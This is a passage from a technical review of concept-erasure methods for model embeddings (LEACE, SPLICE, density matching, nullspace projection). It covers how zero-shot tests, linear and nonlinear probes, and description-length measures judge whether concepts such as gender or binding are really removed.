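Like tests that use object labels, tests that name the concept directly can miss concept information that remains in the embeddings. If paintings and photographs differ only along a direction orthogonal to the difference between the two captions' embeddings, CLIP does no better than chance, although a linear classifier could still tell them apart.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found this pattern in unmodified CLIP. They studied binding, the information about which property belongs to which object. For example, given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP has to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Its accuracy on three collections of computer-generated scenes was 56%, 51% and 50%, where guessing gives 50%. By the usual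 reading of a zero-shot test, the image embeddings contain no information about binding.

They then trained linear probes on the same image embeddings to predict the colour or other property of a particular object. The probes were 96%, 99% and 95% accurate on test scenes with pairings that were absent from the training data. A model that could identify the two colours in a picture, but not which object has which, could guess right half of the time. This is a fairer baseline than the 12% to 25% expected from guessing among all the possible properties. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an image encoder to recognise properties without binding them to objects, and probes on its embeddings reached 66%.

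In a third experiment, simply listing colours and shapes was even less useful. Every picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained a single red sphere. Red objects and spheres were present either way, so only the combination could reveal the extra object. Zero-shot classification with captions stayed at chance, but a linear classifier on the image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture.

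The image and text embeddings both contained the information, but along different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of the image probes with those of the caption probes and found cosine similarities of only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09. They then learned a single matrix to apply to the text embeddings and left the image embeddings unchanged. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. Anyone with labelled examples could use the same method to recover a concept from embeddings that had passed a zero-shot removal test.

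Nobody had tried to remove binding from these embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how often a projection leaves a concept in this state. There is reason to expect it of projections learned from words, because they delete the directions that captions use. In PRISM-mini, an extreme case, the embedding a of any phrase on its list satisfies Pa = 0, so (Pz)·a = z·(Pa) = 0 for every image. A naming test with those phrases gives them all the same score whatever the picture shows, so its chance accuracy follows from the algebra alone. Phrases from outside the list make a better test, but their embeddings may still lie close to the deleted directions.

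One remedy that needs no training is to compare images with other images instead of with text. In Materzyńska and colleagues' experiment, after the projection, CLIP matched photographs with words on them to the right word as text 0.18% of the time, but to a picture of the right word 9.14% of the time. Picture matching was also easier before the projection, at 98.87% against 62.57%, but that explains only a small part of the fiftyfold difference. Even image comparison weighs every remaining direction equally, so it can miss a trace of the concept in a few of them. A classifier trained on the projected embeddings can give those few directions all the weight.

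## Training new classifiers to look for the removed concept

A probe test consists of projecting the embeddings, training a new classifier on some of them to predict the concept, and measuring its accuracy on the rest. The baseline is again the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) calls the difference leakage. If 53.5% of a set of biographies are about men and the probe gets the gender right for 60%, the leakage is 6.5 percentage points.

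### Why the probe must be new

A probe trained before the projection can fail even though the concept is still there. Suppose again that paintings sit at (1, 0.2) and photographs at (−1, −0.2), and that a probe trained on these embeddings classifies every image correctly using only the sign of the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves the probe with a zero for every image, so it gives them all the same label. A new probe trained on the projected embeddings can still classify every image correctly using the second coordinate.

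Re-fitting a classifier for another task can also undo part of a deletion's effect. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues deleted gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of short biographies, then tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Within each profession, they compared the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier labelled correctly. The typical gap between these shares fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the deletion. Re-fitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap to 0.158, which reversed about two-thirds of the improvement.

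### When every linear probe fails

The equal averages that linear guardedness requires can also be stated as a covariance: every entry of the projected embedding must have zero covariance with the concept label. Write x for the projected embedding, and let yⱼ be 1 if an example has concept value j and 0 otherwise. The covariance of xᵢ and yⱼ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If a share pⱼ of the examples has value j, this works out to

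Cov(xᵢ, yⱼ) = pⱼ · (average of xᵢ in group j − average of xᵢ over all examples).

Since pⱼ is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. So all the covariances are zero exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

If all groups have the same average embedding, no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess under the usual training losses, which are convex. A linear probe's average output over a group is its output at the group's average embedding, so this average output is the same for every group. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss over each group is at least the loss from guessing that shared output every time. If the averages differ, starting from the best constant guess and adding a small weight along the difference lowers the loss.

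The criterion also determines the minimum number of dimensions an edit must remove. Multiplying embeddings by a matrix P multiplies their covariances with the labels by P, so P must map the difference between each group's average embedding and the overall average to zero. These differences span at most one dimension fewer than there are concept values. Erasing gender with two values therefore requires removing one direction, and erasing a set of 18 parts of speech requires removing at most 17.

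### Two ways to get there

To reach linear guardedness, iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions of the classifier's weights, and repeats this on what is left until accuracy falls to chance. It often deletes far more than necessary, because a good classifier's weights tend to be larger on coordinates with little noise and so usually don't point along the difference between the group averages.

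For example, suppose paintings average (1, 1) and photographs average (−1, −1), with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by the difference between the averages divided by the variance, so its weights are proportional to (1, 0.25). Deleting that direction leaves about half of the distance between the averages. The next round deletes the only remaining direction.

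LEACE computes its edit in one step. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the differences between the group averages, and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the result is

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] · δ,

where m is the overall average, δ the difference between the group averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The fraction in brackets measures how far x lies towards one group, in the direction a good classifier would use. The edit then moves x by that amount along the line joining the two averages.

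| Edit | Directions left | Accuracy of a new linear probe | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 87% | 0 |
| Nullspace projection, one round | 1 | 65% | 2.6 |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | 0 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Right-angled deletion of (1, 1) | 1 | 50% | 4.5 |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 3.6 |

The difference is much larger in real embeddings. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to delete part-of-speech information from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a probe could still beat the majority rate afterward.

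The guarantee that no linear classifier can find gender has limits. It is exact only for the averages used to compute the edit, so a small difference may remain in new data. It makes a linear classifier's average output over all women equal to its average over all men, but these averages may still differ within a profession, which is why the profession gap could return. It also covers only a single linear stage, and Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier that takes the first one's output probabilities as input may recover the concept.

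### Equal averages, unequal spread

Squaring the coordinate, as in the earlier example where the paintings sat at 1 and −1, also works when the groups overlap. Suppose photographs and paintings are equally common, and one coordinate survives the edit. It is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for both styles, but its standard deviation is 1 for photographs and 3 for paintings. Its covariance with the label is zero, so the best linear probe gives it no weight and is right half of the time.

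The squares average 1 for photographs and 9 for paintings. The best cut-off labels an image a painting if the square is above 2.47. This is right for 88% of photographs and 60% of paintings, or 74% overall. One coordinate separates the two classes poorly, but an embedding has hundreds. With ten independent coordinates of the same kind, a cut-off on the sum of the squares is right 99% of the time, while a linear probe on all ten is still right only 50% of the time.

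A neural network with one hidden layer can learn to approximate squares by itself, so researchers usually use small networks as nonlinear probes.

### What nonlinear probes recover

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small networks to predict the removed concept from three collections of text embeddings after LEACE. LEACE provably defeats linear probes, but these networks still predicted the concept almost as accurately as before the edit. On BERT embeddings of biographies, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 98.6%, where the majority rate is 53.5%. On GloVe word embeddings, accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 96.3%. On tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, accuracy at predicting the dialect fell from 88.0% to 84.5%. Guessing gives 50% on both the GloVe words and the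 tweets.

Avitan and colleagues tested 39 combinations of language model and concept, and LEACE left an average leakage of 18.6 points. When they also deleted the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most, the leakage fell to 8.9 points. Unequal spread, as in the example above, thus accounts for about half of what LEACE left, and possibly more, since two directions may not capture all of it. On CLIP's embeddings of celebrity faces, linear methods left 4 to 7 points of leakage.

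Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, density matching, tries to make the groups' whole distributions equal. It learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r directions, and it compares projected embeddings with a similarity function that falls off smoothly with distance. For two groups it minimises

(average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 · (average similarity between the groups).

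With the right similarity function, this is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The method works better when a linear edit first removes the difference in averages. The table shows the results of this two-stage version on the biographies.

| Edit | Directions kept | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
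| Density matching | 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| Density matching | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Density matching | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Deleting one direction makes the class averages equal, but reducing a nonlinear probe's accuracy to within about 2.5 points of chance required deleting 618 directions, which lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. When a concept is spread across so many directions, removing it by orthogonal projection also removes a lot of other useful information.

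Newer methods replace the projection with a network trained to produce the edited embedding. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, alternates between training an encoder that weakens the statistical dependence on the concept and solving an eigenvalue problem to select features. One version also uses labels for the task whose information should be preserved. The results depend on the training schedule. If the encoder trains for too few epochs, it may lose useful features, and if it trains for too long before the removal starts, the concept becomes harder to remove.

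Simai and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder together. The decoder rebuilds the original embedding from the edited one and the true concept label, so the edited embedding doesn't need to contain the concept, and training penalizes the encoder for including it. On the biographies, classifiers trained on their edited embeddings predicted gender with about 56% accuracy and profession with 74% accuracy. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator reached about 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it also used profession labels.

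Density matching's 65.5% at a similar gender accuracy isn't directly comparable. Simai and colleagues used probes with five hidden layers, trained each three times and reported the highest accuracy, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged five runs of a standard library network. A stronger probe might have found more information about gender in the density-matched embeddings. But Simai and colleagues also ran each method with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off, which favours every method in the comparison.

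Avitan and colleagues use newly trained nonlinear probes as part of the removal. Their method trains a probe, shifts each embedding in a direction that lowers the probe's confidence, and trains a new probe every eight rounds. It shifts embeddings only along directions in which similar, unedited embeddings vary. Combined with the linear and spread-matching steps, this reduced average leakage to 0.0 points when the edit was allowed to lower accuracy on other properties by up to ten points. But they chose the round with the lowest leakage using the same test examples they report it on, so leakage on new examples is probably somewhat higher.

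### Measuring in bits instead of accuracy

Accuracy does not show whether an edit has made a concept harder to learn if a classifier can still learn it. Voita and Titov proposed a finer measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), the number of bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the embeddings. In the usual method, described in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next one. Sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. The total is the description length, and a short one means that the concept is easy to learn from the embeddings.

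Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with one of two equally common labels, and that probes on two different embeddings both eventually give the correct label a probability of 0.99. The first probe reaches that probability after 10 examples and the second after 500, and until then both give each label a probability of 0.5. The description lengths are about 24 and 507 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

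On the biographies, the description length of gender rose nearly sixfold after LEACE, from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Accuracy alone therefore understates the effect of LEACE.

Saillenfest and Lemberger computed the description lengths on 100,000 biographies, where always guessing with the overall proportions of men and women would take just under one bit per label, or about 100 kilobits. Density matching with 150 directions kept has a description length of 192 kilobits, and an older method called FaRM reaches 237. A probe can do worse than guessing only if it makes confident wrong predictions, usually because it has memorised its training examples. So above 100 kilobits, a higher value is evidence of overfitting, not of better removal. The word embeddings show the same effect. When the two-stage method went from 50 directions to 25, accuracy stayed at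 chance but the description length fell from 34.0 to 25.9 kilobits, probably because a probe with fewer inputs memorises less. Papers that report description lengths should therefore also give the description length of a constant guess.

### Faces in CLIP

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, ran both probes and zero-shot tests on the same edit of CLIP. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who removed backgrounds from bird pictures.) They used FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, and applied iterative nullspace projection to the ViT-B/32 embeddings for each attribute in turn. After deleting 1, 5 or 10 directions, they trained new linear probes for all three attributes.

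| Deleted | Race probe | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| 5 gender directions | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| 10 gender directions | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 5 race directions | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| 10 race directions | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 age directions | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 age directions | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |

Deleting a single direction changed the gender probe's accuracy by less than two points and barely changed that of the other two probes. Deleting five lowered the accuracy of the probe for the deleted attribute by 27 to 44 points and that of the others by less than two, so the removal looks very selective. Deleting ten directions for age also removed most of the race and gender information, but deleting ten for gender left the race and age information nearly intact.

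The age column also shows why probe accuracy should be compared with the majority rate. Zhao and colleagues use a baseline of 11.1% for the nine age groups, which is right only if the groups are equally large. That baseline would mean that a lot of age information survives. But the age probe's accuracy hardly changed between five and ten deleted directions, although the second five greatly damaged the other attributes. The accuracy had probably already reached the share of the most common age group.

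For the zero-shot test, they used FACET, a set of photographs labelled with 52 occupations, and deleted five directions. They also added the same vector to every edited embedding. This helps accuracy slightly, and a vector shared by all embeddings can't carry information about any individual. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. The average gap between two demographic groups in how often CLIP assigned an occupation fell from 11.6 to 9.9 points.

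SFID, an earlier method used for comparison, overwrites 100 of the 512 coordinates with constants. It kept zero-shot accuracy at 52.1% and cut the difference between groups to 10.2 points, about as good on both measures as deleting five directions. But a new probe still identified gender 94.0% of the time after SFID, against 67.7% after the deletion. The probes and the zero-shot test used different photographs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both methods weakened the influence of gender on the labels, but SFID left nearly all of the gender information in the embedding. The probes were linear, so even the 67.7% may understate how much gender information remains after the deletion.

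### The class-by-class table with probes

The table of faces is laid out like the table of class-invariance scores, with a row for each deleted subspace and a column for each thing the deletion might change. Its entries are probe accuracies instead of squared lengths.

SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turns such a table into a single score called targeted probe perturbation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features, or latents, chosen from thousands. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, SAEBench takes groups of four classes and trains a probe for each. It then finds the latents that matter most to one class's probe, sets them to zero and measures all four probes again. Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j before the deletion, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the deletion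 of the latents for class i. The score is

(average of Aᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) − (average of Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j).

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the ideal as a table in which accuracy falls only on the diagonal. In a product-review example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), deleting the latents for books lowers the electronics probe from 75% to 70% and the home-supplies probe from 80% to 79%, an average loss of 3 points. If the books probe fell from 85% to 55%, books would contribute 30 − 3 = 27 points to the score.

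Accuracy avoids the main problem with the squared lengths, which is that they depend on how long the vectors are. But the squared lengths need no training and no labels beyond the word lists.

As with the class-invariance score, the way the directions are chosen favours the diagonal entries, because deleting the latents that a probe relies on most is almost certain to reduce that probe's performance. The off-diagonal entries are more informative, since the selection does nothing to preserve performance on the other classes.

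Targeted probe perturbation also reuses the original probes. In a related test for unwanted correlations, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that the probe is not retrained after the latents are deleted. This can test whether a given classifier relies on those latents, but not whether the concept has been removed, since a new probe might recover the class from other latents.

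A single score can also hide differences between attributes. On the faces, the formula gives about 33 points for five deleted directions and about 20 for ten. The deleted attributes are harder to predict at ten, but the score drops because deleting race or age now damages the other attributes. Only the full table shows that the result for gender is better at ten directions than at five.

### What a probe's failure and success can show

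A new probe may fail only because it is too small, is the wrong kind or has too little training data. Simai and colleagues ran three kinds of probe on their edited embeddings of tweets, where always guessing the more common dialect would be right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer network reached 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a method that looks up the most similar training examples 57.3%. If they had used only the network, the dialect would have seemed almost undetectable.

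They also tested whether the edited embeddings still depended on the dialect labels, without training a probe. They computed a statistic that measures how strongly the two are related, and checked whether its value was unusually high compared with its values for 500 random shuffles of the labels. The test found dependence in none of 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of 20 samples of 2,000, and 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. If the embeddings and labels were independent, about 1 sample in 20 would give a false positive at any sample size. Some dialect information survived, but the test needed thousands of tweets to detect it.

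Many tests use few images. Avitan and colleagues, for example, used 1,200 training images and 300 test images per attribute in their test on celebrity faces. With 300 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a leakage of one or two points on a single attribute can't be distinguished from zero.

An edit can also make a concept harder to detect without deleting any of it. Simai and colleagues matched the averages and spreads of toxic and non-toxic text in a language model's embeddings. A new probe identified toxicity 71.3% of the time after the edit, down from 86.8% before it. But the edit is invertible, and when they reversed it first, the probe reached 84.9%. A projection that deletes a direction can't be reversed, but the concept may survive in the remaining directions in a form that a given probe can't detect. Belrose and colleagues point out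 that, in the worst case, an embedding could hold a concept in an encrypted form that no practical probe could decode.

A probe that succeeds on enough examples it wasn't trained on proves that the concept is still in the embedding, but not that the model uses it. Part-of-speech probes do best on BERT's earlier layers, yet when Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to delete part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, BERT's word predictions worsened most at layer 11 of 12.

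It is also hard to measure how much a model uses a concept by deleting it, because the size of the effect depends on the deletion method. Belrose and colleagues deleted linear part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, another language model, and measured its prediction loss in bits per byte of text. LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, and an older method that also equalises the group averages raised it to 3.24. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The older method's increase was about two and a half times as large as LEACE's, most likely because it destroyed more unrelated information.

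## When the concept and the class are correlated

Even an exact deletion can remove class information. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, gender is evidence about profession, and removing all information about gender removes that evidence too. Conversely, anyone who can still identify the nurses can usually guess their gender correctly.

### What an edit has to lose

Write C for the concept, Y for the class and Z for the edited embedding. The entropy H(Y) is the number of bits needed to specify the class, and the mutual information I(Z;Y) is the number of those bits that the embedding supplies. If Z is independent of C, then I(Z;C) = 0 and

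I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,C) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;Y|C) = I(Z;Y|C) ≤ H(Y|C) = H(Y) − I(Y;C),

where the bar means "once C is known". An embedding that identified the class perfectly before the edit must therefore lose at least I(Y;C) bits of class information, the amount that class and concept share.

The loss also limits accuracy. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, all of them professors or nurses, and 90% of the men are professors while 90% of the women are nurses. A classifier whose input is independent of gender has to label the same share p of men and of women as professors. It therefore mislabels at least |0.9 − p| of the men and at least |p − 0.1| of the women. The average of these two error rates is at least 40%, so the classifier's accuracy is at most 60%.

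| People whose profession matches the typical one for their gender | Bits shared by profession and gender | Most bits about profession that can survive | Highest possible accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 60% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 50% |

These limits apply to data in which gender and profession agree at the stated level. The same classifier can do better on test data in which the two are unrelated.

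Even partial removal limits how much of the embedding can be kept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses a bound under which keeping u bits of the original embedding X leaks at least u − H(X|C) bits about the concept C. In the earlier example of four paintings and four photographs, the embedding holds three bits, one of which is style, so H(X|C) is two bits and keeping 2.5 bits leaks at least half a bit of style.

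Simai and colleagues measured the cost in a simulation that varies how strongly the concept depends on the information worth keeping. Each simulated input had three hidden, normally distributed numbers and a concept with four equally common values. To set the concept, they mixed the first number, u, with random noise ε,

s = αu + √(1 − α²) ε,

and cut the range of s into four equally likely bins. At α = 0 the concept is unrelated to the hidden numbers, and at α = 1 the first number determines it. A fixed random network turned the three numbers and the concept into an embedding with 16 entries. They then trained a new eraser and new probes for each of nine values of α.

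The concept probe's accuracy stayed near chance (25%) at every α. The two hidden numbers unrelated to the concept could still be predicted almost perfectly from the edited embedding. The first number became gradually harder to predict as α rose, though most of it survived up to α = 0.5. The simulation is a favourable case, however, because all the dependence passes through one number that has its own entry in the embedding.

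In Simai and colleagues' experiment on toxic text, toxicity was correlated with topic, though not by design. They sorted prompts for a language model into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted toxicity correctly 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An edit that brings a good probe below that level must remove some information about topic. After they matched averages and spreads, a new probe reached 71.3%, which is about as low as a probe should go if the edit is to preserve information about topic.

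### Probes that learn the class instead

These limits apply to an edit that removes the right subspace, but a probe trained on correlated data may identify the wrong one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a concept probe can put weight on class information even when the concept's own coordinates already identify it with 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns the margin, the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest examples. On linearly separable data, long training with the usual losses tends towards the classifier with the largest margin. If class information helps separate the few examples nearest the boundary, using it widens the margin without raising accuracy.

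For example, suppose the embeddings of 100 people have profession in the first entry and gender in the second. There are 45 male professors at (1, 1), 45 female nurses at (−1, −1), five male nurses at (−1, 3) and five female professors at (1, −3). A gender probe that uses only the second entry classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe along the diagonal (1, 1) also classifies everyone correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training for the largest margin selects the diagonal.

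| Deleted direction | Male professors | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female professors | New gender probe | New profession probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) | 100% | 100% |
| Second entry | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 90% | 100% |
| Diagonal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) | 55% | 55% |

Deleting the second entry is the correct edit, but the gender probe still scores 90% because profession predicts gender. Deleting the diagonal moves 90 of the 100 people to the same point and brings the gender probe close to chance. A researcher who ranked the two edits by the removal test would choose to delete the diagonal, which ruins the profession information. The retention test would show the damage, but the researcher could easily attribute it to the unavoidable overlap between gender and profession.

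Kumar and colleagues then tested iterative nullspace projection, which relies on such probes, on four text datasets. They started with a "clean" classifier, trained on examples that shared one concept value so that the concept could not help it predict the class. They froze this classifier and applied the projection to its input. A correct removal should have left its accuracy unchanged.

In a synthetic task, the class was whether a sentence contained a number word and the concept was the sentence's length. The clean classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. In two tasks with tweets, it ended below 60%.

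A common safeguard is to stop deleting directions once class accuracy drops. In the synthetic task where class and concept agreed 80% of the time, this left a classifier whose predicted probabilities changed by about 25 percentage points when sentence length changed, which was more than before the edit. The early rounds of deletion had mixed length information into the coordinates that the classifier used.

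This weakens the diagnostic use of removal in *Amnesic Probing*, because here accuracy dropped for classifiers that did not use the concept.

Kumar and colleagues also tried adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a concept probe fails on it. On MultiNLI the probe's accuracy fell only to the rate at which class and concept agree, which a probe could reach from the class alone. This is consistent with complete removal but doesn't prove it, because their theory shows that a representation that retains the concept can produce the same probe accuracy as one without it.

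They recommend measuring whether the classifier relies on the concept, using a spuriousness score

|1 − a/a*|,

where a is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the correlation and a* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If the edited model gets 60% of them right and the clean one 80%, the score is 0.25. Unlike worst-group accuracy, the score allows for the possibility that these examples are hard for any classifier. They also suggest a simple check: a removal method should leave a clean classifier as it was.

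### Holding the class covariance fixed

LEACE uses group averages instead of a probe's weights, so it doesn't have the margin problem, but correlation affects the averages too. In the example, the men's average embedding is (0.8, 1.2) and the women's is (−0.8, −1.2), so the difference between them reflects profession as well as gender. Any edit that achieves linear guardedness has to delete the direction of that difference, (2, 3).

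The edit can still vary in where it places what remains. A right-angled projection has no such freedom, because the deleted directions determine the whole map, but an oblique one does. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use this freedom to protect the class. Let the columns of Σ_C hold the covariances of the embedding's entries with the concept labels, and those of Σ_Y the covariances with the class labels. Their method, SPLICE, finds the matrix P that moves the embeddings the least, in average squared distance, subject to

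PΣ_C = 0 and PΣ_Y = Σ_Y.

LEACE solves the same problem with only the first condition. For data with a mean of zero, the SPLICE solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

Here W is the rescaling that LEACE uses, and W⁺ undoes it. The columns of U span everything orthogonal to the rescaled Σ_C. The columns of V span the rescaled Σ_Y and everything orthogonal to both rescaled covariances. No solution exists if the two covariances share a direction, because the edit would have to both remove and preserve it.

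*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which calls the method SPLINCE, points out that preserving only the length of the class covariance would generally be a weaker requirement. The covariance vector could still change direction, which would make a classifier fixed beforehand inaccurate.

In the example, the profession covariance points along (5, 3), and SPLICE sends an embedding (z₁, z₂) to

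((3z₁ − 2z₂)/9) · (5, 3).

The projection sends (2, 3) to zero and leaves (5, 3) unchanged, but it moves the male nurses from (−1, 3) to (−5, −3), nearly twice as far from the origin.

Some stretching of this kind is inevitable. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) considers two directions with cosine similarity ρ, one to delete and one to keep. Deleting the first by orthogonal projection leaves only 1 − ρ² of the second's squared length. A linear map that deletes the first and fully preserves the second must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

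| Cosine similarity ρ | Squared length left by a right-angled deletion | Minimum stretching if the other direction is preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |

They showed the last case in 30 small networks that stored two features in opposite directions along one axis. Deleting one feature's direction reduced its detection to chance but more than doubled the average squared error in reconstructing the other, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE had about the same effect, with an error of 0.044.

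### Same deletion, same re-fitted classifier

Holstege and colleagues' second theorem limits what SPLICE can achieve. It states that if two projections delete the same directions but place the remainder in different subspaces, linear classifiers trained on the two sets of projected embeddings make identical predictions for every input. This holds when the classifiers are trained with no penalty on the size of their weights and a loss that has a single best solution.

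The proof constructs an invertible linear map F that takes any embedding after projection A to the same embedding after projection B. Such a map exists because two embeddings that coincide after A differ only by something A deletes. B deletes it too, so they also coincide after B. If a classifier has weights θ on the A-projected embeddings, the weights (F⁻¹)ᵀθ give the same outputs on the B-projected embeddings. Any fit possible with one projection is therefore possible with the other, and since the best solution is unique, training finds classifiers with the same outputs.

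The theorem applies whether the classifier predicts the class or the concept. Linear probes re-fitted without a weight penalty therefore give the same results for SPLICE, LEACE and an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions, even though the edited embeddings differ. Their results depend only on which directions the edit removed. The results of a classifier fixed before the edit, such as the one in zero-shot classification, generally also depend on which subspace the edit projects onto.

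The two kinds of test can give very different results for the 100 people. Suppose the difference between the class-name embeddings for "professor" and "nurse" is (1, 2), so that the frozen classifier depends heavily on gender. The re-fitted classifier uses least squares.

| Edit | Male professors | Male nurses | Frozen classifier, profession | Re-fitted classifier, profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
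| None | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 90% | 100% |
| Right-angled deletion of (2, 3) | (0.23, −0.15) | (−2.08, 1.38) | 0% | 100% |
| LEACE | (0.2, −0.2) | (−1.8, 1.8) | 0% | 100% |
| SPLICE | (0.56, 0.33) | (−5, −3) | 100% | 100% |

The points for female nurses and female professors are the mirror images of these. All three edits delete the same direction and preserve all the information about profession, but two of them flip every label the frozen classifier assigns. Zero-shot accuracy could therefore collapse after an edit that lost no class information, or rise after one that only moved it.

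All three edits also reduce a re-fitted least-squares gender probe to a constant guess. But the edited embeddings still encode profession, which is enough to identify the gender of 90 of the 100 people. This doesn't violate the 60% limit, which applies only if the edited embedding is independent of gender. Linear guardedness is a weaker condition than independence.

The theorem no longer applies when training penalises large weights, as it often does. If a projection shrinks the class information, the classifier needs larger weights to compensate, which the penalty discourages.

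### SPLICE and LEACE on biographies

Holstege and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, the dataset of biographies used in earlier tests of gender erasure. They trained BERT to recognise professors, then created versions of the data in which the probability that a man was a professor, and that a woman was not, ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. The test set had no correlation between gender and being a professor. They deleted gender from BERT's final embeddings with each method and re-fitted a classifier with a penalty on its weights.

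As the correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and the right-angled deletion in both average and worst-group accuracy. At a correlation of 0.9, LEACE preserved 7% of the squared length of the profession covariance and the right-angled deletion 0.1%, while SPLICE preserved all of it by construction. When Holstege and colleagues weakened the weight penalty, the difference between the methods shrank until it was indistinguishable from zero, as the theorem predicts.

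On the full dataset, with all 28 professions and the natural correlation, SPLICE had no clear advantage over LEACE. The gender gap in the table is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their profession, in percentage points.

| Edit | Frozen classifier, accuracy | Frozen, gender gap | Re-fitted classifier, accuracy | Re-fitted, gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
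| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| Right-angled deletion | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

The frozen classifier lost about three points after the orthogonal projection, and re-fitting it recovered them, so the projection had moved information about profession without removing it. All the re-fitted accuracies are within one standard error of each other. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender and profession are less closely related in the full dataset than in the versions they constructed. SPLICE therefore helps most when the correlation is extreme and the classifier is frozen or penalised.

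Frozen tests suit language models because re-training a model's final layer is rarely practical. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotype links it to men and another for factual links, which separate "waiter" from "waitress". The researchers aimed to remove the effect of stereotype and keep the effect of fact. The table shows the factor by which the odds multiply when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

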